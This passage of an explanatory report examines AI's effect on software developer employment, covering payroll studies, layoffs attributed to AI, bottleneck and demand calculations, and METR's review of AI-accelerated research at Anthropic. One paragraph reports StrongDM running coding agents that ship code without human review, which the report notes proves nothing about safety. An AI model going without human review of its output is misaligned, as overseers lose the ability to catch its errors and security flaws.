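Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms with records back to 2018. They repeated the comparison while holding other characteristics of the occupations constant. If interest rates were the cause, for example, the gap should shrink among occupations equally sensitive to them.

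| Held constant | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not clearly different from zero |

Interest rates make almost no difference. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect overall employment but do little to explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. However, their measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate rises hurt software.

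Education matters much more, which can be read in two ways. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and recent graduates may have learned less because of the pandemic, in which case AI is responsible for at most half of the gap. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, and then holding education constant removes part of AI's own effect. The researchers treat the two estimates as a range. They also found a gap among jobs that seldom require a degree, which suggests that education doesn't explain the whole gap.

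Exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in them rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations early in the pandemic, then fell roughly back to normal by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It kept falling for more than three years, bringing the total fall to about 30 points. A simple correction after the boom wouldn't explain that further decline.

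The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Their estimates are closest in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. These sectors include computer systems design, finance and software publishing, where about half of all developers work.

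The headline number has gone from 13% to 16% to 19%, which makes the decline look faster than it was because the last figure was calculated differently. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported the 16% figure in November. That figure and the earlier 13% allowed for changes at each firm, so that a company-wide hiring freeze wouldn't count as an effect of AI. The 19% figure does not. By this simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) explains that the firm-level estimates still point in the same direction but now depend more on technical choices. It describes all of these results as patterns, not as measurements of what AI caused.

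### The 20% fall among young developers

Those figures combine dozens of occupations. For software, journalists usually quote a fall of about 20% in employment among developers aged 22 to 25, but they disagree about when it began. International Business Times and Tech Times UK date it from 2024. The newsletter writer Yesha Sivan, citing the Stanford payroll study directly, gives the period as October 2022 to July 2025.

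The earlier date is almost certainly right. The later one comes from Stanford's *AI Index 2026*, an annual survey of the field, which seems to have repeated the payroll finding with the wrong starting year. The date affects how much of the fall might be due to AI. A 20% fall since 2024 would have come entirely after the worst of the slump in software hiring, so AI would be a likely cause. A fall since October 2022 includes that slump, so some of the fall would probably have happened without AI.

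Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the same gap when they left out computer occupations. This is good evidence that over-hiring at technology companies and the tax rule don't explain what happened to young workers generally, since neither would have had much effect on customer service. Both may still have mattered for developers. Young developers lost more ground by mid-2025 than young workers in exposed occupations had lost by mid-2026, either because AI affects programming more than other work or because both AI and the technology slump hurt developers.

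The fall is also weak evidence about developers as a whole. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample. If they made up a tenth of developers, a 20% fall in their number would reduce total developer employment by 2%, which slight growth among older developers could offset.

### Studies that find other causes or no effect

Several researchers who used other data put less weight on AI. Frank and others, in a study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI and lower junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. One possible reason is that companies are less willing to train beginners whom they rarely meet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't reproduce the remote-work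 result with payroll data, so it may depend on the data source.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported that chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development. The study linked surveys about chatbots to official records. Denmark is a useful comparison because it didn't have the American tax rule, but the data end in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

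Other work supports the Stanford result. Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records, which cover far more employers than ADP does. Her findings also point to reduced hiring and suggest that interest rates played only a limited role. A study of unemployment claims in California found some signs of higher layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, so in some places the effect may include layoffs as well as reduced hiring.

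Most studies that looked for a general loss of jobs to AI, including the Stanford one, found none. Studies that looked at young workers in occupations exposed to AI more often found a decline, and they mainly disagree about how much of it to attribute to AI.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. From January through October 2026, employers attributed 121,401 cuts to AI, more than twice the 54,836 in all of 2025. The German article *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) reports another 20,992 in November, which brought the total to 142,393, or about 21% of all cuts announced in 2026.

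An announced cut may be a layoff or a vacancy that the company has decided not to fill, and some announced cuts never take place, as CME Group (2026) explains. The count also covers every industry and occupation. Even if all 142,393 people had been software developers, they would have been only 8% of the profession.

Employers supply the reasons themselves, and nobody checks them. Sometimes employers only imply a reason. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that Procter & Gamble and Allstate "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" their large cuts in November to AI, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). A company may also have several reasons for a cut and mention the one that sounds best.

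The totals vary widely. The first figure below comes from Financial Express' *US job cuts plunge 40%* (2026), and the second is the difference between that figure and the October total.

| Period in 2026 | Announced cuts attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| January to June | 101,743 |
| July to October | 19,658 |
| November | 20,992 |

Employers attributed 38,579 job cuts to AI in May and 1,265 in October, a drop of 97%. AI models improved during those months, so the monthly count can't be a good measure of what AI can do. It probably depends heavily on when a few large companies announce cuts. The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026) reported that by October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the most common reason for the year's cuts.

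November differed from earlier months in who cited AI for layoffs and why. Challenger said the companies included consumer goods makers and insurers, "not just technology companies", and that they were linking AI to long-term plans for how they work, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). One month is too little to establish a trend, but this is roughly what we would expect to see if AI were starting to replace workers outside technology.

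Layoffs in general remain rare. Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, 71% more than in October, but the total for the first 11 months of the year was 41% lower than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). In the week before the report came out, 181,000 Americans made a first claim for unemployment benefits, the fewest since 1969. Even that was more than the number of job cuts that employers announced and attributed to AI in the first 11 months.

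### Block, Snap and Intuit

AI washing of layoffs means attributing job cuts to AI when they mainly have other causes. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) compared what three companies announced with what reporters found. They argue that AI won't cause mass layoffs of engineers, so they aren't neutral, but most of the facts they cite are easy to check.

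Jack Dorsey, the founder of the payments company Block, announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026. He said AI allowed smaller teams to work in a new way and pointed to improvements in AI models in late 2025. Reporters then found that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under severe financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, wrote that the company had pushed AI on everyone but she saw "very limited gains in productivity". Block offered her a 75% pay rise to stay, but she turned it down and resigned.

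Takeda's experience on one team can't show what AI did for the whole company, and the timing of the layoffs is better evidence. By most accounts the models improved in late 2025, but Dorsey announced the layoffs only about three months later, which is little time to discover that a company can run without 4,000 of its employees. He may have sincerely expected AI to make up for their loss, but the company had grown so fast that it had an obvious reason to cut jobs even without AI.

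Snap, the owner of Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI. But an investor had just campaigned publicly for Snap to cut costs, its shares had fallen more than 30% in 2026, and it had lost money in every full year since 2017. About 150 of the lost jobs, in many different roles, were in the division that makes augmented-reality products. If AI had determined who was laid off, the cuts should have fallen mainly on programmers and others in jobs exposed to AI throughout the company.

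AI could still have influenced Snap's decision. Even when an investor's demands explain why a company cuts costs in a particular month, better coding tools may affect how many engineers it thinks it can manage without. Snap's public statements don't show how many of the 1,000 it would have kept without those tools.

Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, announced about 3,000 job cuts in May, at the same time as deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. News outlets presented the cuts as a reorganisation around AI, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many layers of management. This doesn't fit the definition of AI washing, because the AI explanation came from the press. A count of headlines about AI layoffs would therefore overstate how many layoffs executives themselves attribute to AI.

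### New York's layoff notices

In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask about AI on the notices that companies must file before a mass layoff. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor learned from the state's labour department that one company, the coffee maker Nespresso, had ticked it by late May 2026. Its layoff affected 46 of the roughly 25,000 people who lost their jobs in the layoffs covered by the notices, or 0.2%. That is about a hundredth of the share of job cuts attributed to AI in Challenger's national count for 2026.

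The two numbers cover different places and partly different periods, but companies' incentives probably explain more of the difference. An executive speaking to investors may want to present a layoff as a sign of progress. Someone filling in a government form gains nothing by mentioning AI, and may worry about bad publicity or awkward questions from officials. The true share is therefore probably between 0.2% and 21%, and neither source helps much to narrow that range.

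Surveys suggest that the exaggeration is common. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one in which 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because people react better to that than to news of financial trouble. J. P. Gownder of the research company Forrester says that nine out of ten times he asks, companies planning such layoffs don't have a tested AI system ready to take over the work.

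### Cuts made in anticipation of AI

Some of those companies may have cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do, rather than using it as an excuse. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, published by *Harvard Business Review* in January 2026, 21% said their organisation had made large cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, and another 39% said it had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% said it had made large cuts because of AI it had already put to use.

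Executives' survey answers are also stated reasons, so some of the 21% may have had financial motives they preferred not to mention. But the result shows why "Did AI cause this layoff?" can have two correct answers. Suppose a company dismisses three of its ten developers because its chief executive expects agents to do their work within a year. AI caused the layoff in the sense that a forecast about it led to the dismissals, but the layoff is not evidence that agents can do the work. If agents can't, the remaining seven developers will fall behind and the company may have to hire again.

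Forecasts like Amodei's can therefore affect employment before anyone knows whether they are right, which makes layoffs a poor test of them. If many executives believe that AI will soon do all of a software engineer's work, layoffs will rise whether or not it can, so the increase will partly reflect how persuasive the forecast was.

### What layoff records miss

AI may have affected jobs even though most AI layoff stories are weak. Dismissals cost money in severance, damage morale, and remove people who know how the company's systems work and could direct AI well, so a cautious employer would sooner leave posts empty as people resign. Neither Challenger's count nor New York's notices would record this, because companies don't announce the posts they leave empty.

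The Stanford data fit this explanation, since the gap for young workers came from lower hiring while departures fell. The steep drop in software vacancies alongside a small drop in employment also fits. But a hiring freeze, like a layoff, can have causes other than AI. High interest rates and earlier over-hiring also lead companies to leave posts empty, and those causes were strongest in 2022 and 2023, when software vacancies fell fastest.

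Software vacancies have risen since May 2025 compared with other vacancies, which is evidence against the idea that agents are now leading employers to stop hiring developers in general. Senior vacancies have led the recovery, as we would expect if agents were mainly replacing the work of beginners. This is a rough check, but it supports a real but limited effect, mostly on people trying to enter the profession.

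Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI, even if it does none of the work. International Business Times reported that Andy Challenger said in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. The Los Angeles Times likewise described AI investment in Silicon Valley as growing "at the expense of jobs" in 2025. At the median salary, a company that cancels two developer vacancies frees about $272,000 a year, which it might spend on computing power or subscriptions to AI models.

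A company that cuts developers to pay for AI has fewer developers because of AI, even if the AI never writes usable code. Such cuts may explain a good part of the job losses at technology companies, which are spending heavily on AI, but no public data separate them from cuts made because AI took over the work. If spending on AI slows down, companies could afford to restore the jobs they cut to pay for it, but they would have little reason to restore jobs whose work AI can do.

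## If AI writes the code, why are developers still needed?

Developers spend most of their time on things other than writing code. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) cites a 2019 study of about 6,000 Microsoft developers, who spent 15% of a typical day reading or writing code, 14% debugging and 15% in meetings. How many developers a company keeps once AI writes its code depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper, and on how long AI remains worse than people at the rest of the job.

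### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three layers:

- **Decide:** work out what problem to solve, what the software must do and what to build first.
- **Execute:** design the code and write it.
- **Deliver:** test the software, connect it to other systems, keep it running and answer for it when it fails.

Suppose a hospital wants to let patients change their appointments online. Someone has to decide whether a patient can cancel an hour beforehand and who gets the free slot. An AI agent might then write the code in an afternoon. Before the hospital switches it on, someone has to connect it to a 20-year-old booking system and make sure it never shows one patient's records to another. Someone also has to take responsibility if it double-books a surgeon.

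Narayanan and Kapoor say AI has already compressed the middle layer and that better models won't do the same to the outer two. Deciding what to build requires knowledge of users, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes the law. Once AI can make a particular decision well, competitors can use it too, so the decision no longer gives any company an advantage and people move on to harder ones. In the delivery layer, somebody has to be accountable. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability law, regulation and professional norms can keep a person in that position even if AI becomes technically good enough to do without one. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting.

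Even Mechanize, a company that wants to automate everything, accepts part of this argument. Its *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts that AI will soon write the vast majority of code but that most engineering jobs won't immediately disappear. It points out that compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor, already generate nearly all machine code and came nowhere near ending the profession.

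Some of the evidence for the argument comes from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between coding agents and open-source developers who agreed to be recorded. Only 44% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes. The most common request was for help understanding existing code (19% of requests), while 13% of requests were for new code. When developers let the agent work unchecked, its code introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that these volunteers may not be typical developers.

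Supervising agents is also work. Simon Willison, though enthusiastic about them, has said that it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11am. *Fragments* (2026), a post on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes a thesis that calls this "supervisory engineering work": directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Enterprise Software User Roles* (Unger, Valarini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift towards oversight at SAP, based on interviews with 20 experienced professionals and a workshop with 24. According to Fortune (2026), Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the outer layers are "arguably expanding", partly because lower coding costs make it easier to start projects.

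All of this is good evidence that people still do the outer layers in 2026, but much weaker evidence that they always will, because an agent that made fewer mistakes would need less supervision.

### The limit on gains from faster coding

An illustrative calculation shows why very fast coding can produce modest gains. Suppose coding takes 40% of a developer's time and AI makes it ten times faster, while everything else takes as long as before:

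time per piece of software = 0.60 + 0.40 ÷ 10 = 0.64

output per developer = 1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56 times as much

If AI made coding instant, the total time would fall to 0.60 of its old level and output per developer would reach its maximum, 1.67 times the old level. That is only about 7% more output than if AI made coding ten times faster.

In the Microsoft study, developers spent 39% of the day on coding, close to the 40% figure, if coding includes debugging, running tests and writing documentation. Reading and writing code alone took 15%, so if AI speeds up only those two tasks, the maximum overall speedup drops to 1.18 times.

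The calculation also assumes that faster coding doesn't create work elsewhere. If the additional code makes the other 60% of the job take 10% longer, output per developer rises to 1.43 times its original level instead of 1.56. If the other work takes 60% longer, the gain disappears.

### More code, few more releases

The best test of whether such a limit exists is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. It covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

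| Measure | Output after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17 times as much |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this study as showing eight times as much code but only 30% more releases, but those figures come from two separate results. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code about eightfold and releases by 20%. All the tools together raised lines of code about 17-fold and releases by 30%. Both correct pairings support their argument more strongly than the one they cite.

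Demirer and colleagues also estimated how easily AI's output can replace human effort at the next stage of the work. On their scale, zero means it can't replace any, and their estimate was 0.25. At any value below one, fully automating coding still produces only a limited gain, as in the 40% example.

There seems to be a similar gap inside companies between the code written and the work finished. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed coding records, task lists and calendars from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. After firms adopted agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, but the number of tasks they finished didn't clearly change, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment, but their estimate is too imprecise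 to exclude a fall of up to 13.8% in engineering staff.

Some organisations can't tell what the extra code is worth. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes one where AI-generated code went from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. A practitioner there had no way to convert lines of code into a value in pounds.

These studies have limitations. Demirer and colleagues couldn't observe most of the software that companies build for their own use, and a release can contain more improvements than it used to. Both datasets end by spring 2026, and the agents have improved a good deal since. But a 17-fold increase in code with so few extra releases is hard to explain unless something other than coding was holding developers back.

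### What cheaper software does to employment

If each developer produces 1.56 times as much, a company that wants the same amount of software needs 36% fewer developers. But software becomes cheaper to make, so customers may buy more of it. People who expect this to protect developers' jobs often cite the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

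Whether jobs grow or shrink depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price changes. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises the quantity people buy by about 2%. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) showed that technology that makes workers more productive increases employment in their industry if the elasticity is above 1 and reduces it if below 1.

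His result is easy to apply to the 40% example. If the price of software falls in line with labour costs and the elasticity is a constant *e*, people buy 1.56^*e* times as much software. Each developer makes 1.56 times as much, so:

employment relative to before = 1.56^*e* ÷ 1.56 = 1.56^(*e* − 1)

| Elasticity | Software bought | Developers employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 times as much | 0.80 times as many |
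| 1 | 1.56 times | Same number |
| 1.5 | 1.95 times | 1.25 times |

The assumption about prices is optimistic for developers. If their pay makes up only half the price of software, and the rest goes to computing, sales and profit, the price falls by 18% instead of 36%. An elasticity of 1.5 would then mean 14% fewer developers, and it would have to be about 2.25 to keep them all employed.

Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how elastic demand for software is. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "highly" elastic, but they base this on history: the United States went from almost no programmers in 1950 to millions, while the amount of software grew a millionfold. According to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), whether demand will grow faster than costs fall is an empirical question that productivity gains can't settle.

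*Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that American software output has grown about 9.3% a year after adjusting for prices. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Dividing the growth in output by the growth in productivity gives a crude elasticity of 1.5 to 2.5, which would be enough to create jobs.

But that division treats all the growth in demand as a response to cheaper software. People also bought more software because they had smartphones, faster internet connections and more money. If those changes alone would have raised demand by 4% a year, cheaper software explains only 5.3 of the 9.3 percentage points of annual growth. The elasticity would then be about 0.9 at the recent rate of productivity growth, and better tools would be slightly reducing the number of developers while other causes increased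 it. The growth rates don't show whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

Demand probably differs between kinds of software. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores from mid-2025, but total use of newly launched apps didn't increase. Consumers have limited time to spend on their phones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more growth in business software, because companies still do many things by hand. The essay *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026) gives the example of dentists, schools and government departments, which have terrible websites because they can't afford better ones at current prices.

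### Cotton workers

An industry can gain jobs from technology for generations and then lose them, as American cotton textiles did. During the 19th century, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour.

Bessen estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. When cloth was expensive, most people owned few clothes, so a lower price led them to buy a lot more. By the late 20th century, most people already had plenty of clothes. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. Imports took some of those jobs, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. The elasticity of demand for steel also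 fell, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982.

The estimates are rough, and software may be further from saturation than cloth ever was, because it has so many uses. But cotton's history is a reason to doubt the formula's assumption that elasticity is constant. Demand for software has kept up with productivity for decades, as demand for cloth once did, but it may not keep up through a much larger fall in price. If AI cuts costs as fast as its developers expect, demand for software could become saturated within ten years, a process that took more than a century for cotton.

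### If AI takes over the outer layers

In the calculations so far, people still do 60% of the work. Executives who forecast the end of software jobs mostly expect that share to shrink. Asked how Anthropic's need for engineers fitted with Amodei's Davos forecast, Boris Cherny replied that "Dario is talking about what's next", ITPro reported.

Agents are already moving into the outer layers. GitHub says agents took part in one in three proposed code changes in October 2026, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier (Expansión, *Hay más empleos para programadores, pero la IA complica el camino*, 2026). *Software Factories, Light and Dark* describes a loop in which agents build software from a queue of requests, automated checks test it, and monitoring of the live system adds new requests to the queue. A person still controls the review before anything goes live.

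At least one company uses AI agents to produce code for live use without human review. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can access computer systems, set up a team in July 2025 to work without any hand-written code. People write the specifications, agents produce the code from them, and people step in when the system as a whole goes wrong. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* finds it striking that a security team regards human review as an obstacle. This is one company's account of its own work, so it shows that a business can operate this way but not that doing so is safe.

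*We are all Product Engineers now* argues that agents will follow this path everywhere. Its author thinks agents are mediocre at reviewing, testing, deploying and monitoring software, but sees "nothing structural" that would stop them from learning. If that is right, the 40% in the bottleneck calculation holds only for now. If AI could do 80% of the job ten times faster, output per developer would rise about 3.6-fold, and at 90% it would rise more than fivefold.

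Higher demand for software also stops protecting developers at some point. In *Jevons Inversion*, davidsj points out that the Jevons argument assumes the same people do the extra work. If agents can do every layer of the work more cheaply than a person, a company that wants another program will pay for more computing power instead of hiring someone.

The change from protection to collapse could be abrupt. The table below gives another illustration, starting with 100 developers and an elasticity of 1.5. It assumes that the AI used to make a program costs a tenth of what the developers' labour originally cost, and that the program's price covers both AI and labour.

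| Human work left in each program | Price | Programs sold | Developers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, no AI | 1.00 | 1.0 times | 100 |
| 64% | 0.74 | 1.6 times | 101 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 6.1 times | 122 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 11.2 times | 112 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 17.2 times | 86 |
| 1% | 0.11 | 27.4 times | 27 |
| None | 0.10 | 31.6 times | 0 |

Employment is still above its starting level when AI does 90% of the work, but then collapses. With a lower elasticity, or one that falls as it did for cotton, the decline would start much earlier. Either way, healthy employment today is compatible with both sides' predictions, that AI will stop at the middle layer or that it will take over everything.

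Narayanan and Kapoor have two replies to this argument, but neither fully answers it. They say people will move up to higher-level decisions as AI takes over the lower ones, which assumes that people stay better than AI at the higher ones. They may for some time, since Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) concedes that his framework holds only until some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any lab achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

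Their other answer, accountability, is stronger. A hospital can't sue an agent, so it will want a company, and probably a named person, to be responsible for the software. But even if the law requires a responsible person, it may not require many. One engineer could sign off the work of 50 agents, just as one crane operator moves what used to take a large gang of labourers. Accountability is a good reason to expect that some developers will remain, but it is little help in predicting whether there will be 100,000 or two million.

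### Signs that AI is taking over the outer layers

Because total employment would give so little warning, other measures would be more informative:

| What to look for | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| Releases grow nearly as fast as code | Releases up 30%, code up about 17-fold (Demirer and colleagues) |
| People spend less time reviewing each change, and failures don't increase | Review times rose after firms adopted agents (Chen and Stratton) |
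| Banks, hospitals and other cautious organisations stop reviewing code, and their insurers accept it | StrongDM has stopped, but it is a technology company experimenting with its own product |
| Vacancies for senior developers fall while software output keeps growing | Senior vacancies grew in the year to May 2026 |

Senior vacancies may be the best indicator, since senior developers do much of the deciding and checking. Indeed Hiring Lab found that occupations more exposed to AI generally had the strongest recovery in vacancies over that year, the opposite of what full automation would produce. Any of these measures could mislead by itself. For example, senior vacancies also fall in a recession, and review times fall if people stop reading carefully.

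By all four measures, AI had not taken over the outer layers by the spring of 2026. Review times deserve the closest attention over the next year because Chen and Stratton found the bottleneck in review, and agents that write better code would ease that bottleneck even if they never reviewed any code themselves.

### Why junior developers can lose when the profession grows

Junior developers usually get the well-defined tasks, such as fixing a known bug or adding a field to a form. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that AI mostly displaces this routine coding, which companies give to juniors and offshore teams, while senior developers bear the burden of checking its output. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, similarly argues that AI can now do much of the routine research, analysis and writing in junior office jobs generally.

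The 40% example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a company has five juniors who spend 70% of their time coding and five seniors who spend 10%, an average of 40%. If AI again makes coding ten times faster and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers will want nearly twice as much software.

| | Before | After, same amount of software | After, with higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|
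| Juniors | 5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Seniors | 5 | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Total | 10 | 6.4 | 12.5 |

The company employs 25% more developers than before but 28% fewer juniors. This fits American employment data, in which developers in their early twenties have done much worse than the rest of the profession.

The example assumes that companies will keep dividing work the same way, but they may not. AI could let juniors take on harder tasks sooner. Unger and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which developers, especially junior ones, used AI to work on parts of a system outside their speciality. At Microsoft, juniors gained more from agents than mid-level engineers did. A junior with good agents might therefore be a bargain. But the company has to trust the junior to notice when an agent is wrong, and juniors have the least practice at that.

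### Where the next senior developers come from

Juniors have also learned by doing routine work. Someone who has spent three years fixing bugs knows how systems fail, and later uses that knowledge to review other people's code. In *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, a talk at a software conference, Allan (2026) described a "supervision paradox" in which companies need skilled people to oversee AI, but relying on AI stops juniors from becoming skilled.

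Juniors who do get jobs may learn less from them. Scientific American reports that those who rely too much on AI may struggle to understand and finish the code it generates. Judy Hanwen Shen, a researcher at Anthropic, told the magazine that the goal should be "to use AI to deepen" people's thinking rather than to avoid thinking. Some juniors will do that, but employers with deadlines usually reward whoever finishes first.

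The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose the profession has 100 senior developers, five leave every year, and five juniors who started five years earlier replace them. If companies halve their junior hiring now, the number of seniors stays at 100 for five years, because the juniors who will be promoted in that time already have jobs. After that, only two or three juniors are ready each year to replace the five seniors who leave. Ten years after the cut, there are about 88 seniors, while the company in the example above wanted 78% more seniors.

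No single company has much reason to prevent this. If it pays to train a junior, a competitor can hire the trained developer away, so each company would rather others did the training. Higher pay for seniors would eventually draw more people into the profession, and companies that can't find seniors would have to start training again. Either way, new seniors would take years to arrive because they need that long to gain experience.

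AI could also make the shortage irrelevant by learning to do what senior developers do. Companies that have stopped hiring juniors are in effect relying on this. If agents can review and answer for software by the early 2030s, those companies will have saved the cost of training people they didn't need. Otherwise, they will be competing for a shrinking number of experienced developers while having far more code to check.

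## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. METR, the non-profit that ran the developer trials, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence from the published version, so readers can't check it. Other causes could also explain a good part of the change. This matters for jobs because, if AI research keeps accelerating, the failures of today's agents are a poor guide to what agents will do in 2028.

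### How AI could shorten the time to a better model

A lab improves its models by running experiments. A researcher has an idea, such as a different mix of training data, writes code to test it on a small model, runs the code and interprets the result. The lab then combines the ideas that worked in a much larger training run. AI can write the code, launch the experiment, work out why it crashed, analyse the result and suggest what to try next. If the new model is better at these tasks, the next one should arrive sooner.

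Suppose an experiment takes two days of coding, three days of computer time and one day of analysis. If AI cuts the coding to a fifth of a day and the analysis to half a day, the experiment takes 3.7 days instead of six, and the researcher can run about 1.6 times as many experiments. Computer time now makes up about four-fifths of the total, and even instant coding would save only another fifth of a day.

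Researchers can run several experiments at once, but they share the same machines. If the machines can handle 100 experiments a month and the staff already keep them busy, writing code for 300 mostly means that more experiments wait their turn. The lab then gains only if AI reduces the computing time each experiment needs or helps choose 100 better experiments, and choosing them takes research judgement.

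There are some signs that AI can contribute ideas. In July, METR (2026) pointed to reports of AI improving on the best known solutions to optimisation problems, some of them in AI research. One example was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR cautioned that these contributions are hard to compare with human effort, and that people are more likely to report successes than failures.

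Even if AI speeds up research, progress accelerates only while AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose each generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next generation takes 1.2 times as much research because the easy discoveries run out. If one generation took 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 9.6 months, and the one after that 7.7. If each generation instead takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, every one takes 12 months, even though AI keeps speeding up research.

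### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on what METR calls unprecedented access to a lab's internal data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing use, staff numbers, spending on agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

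Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a checkable result, about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

There were good reasons to expect a smaller speed-up. METR points out that discoveries yield less over time and that past progress depended heavily on growth in computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in something else. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial one.

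Anthropic's staff described the first part of the loop working much as the theory predicts. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

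### The index behind the estimate

The most precise figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year earlier.

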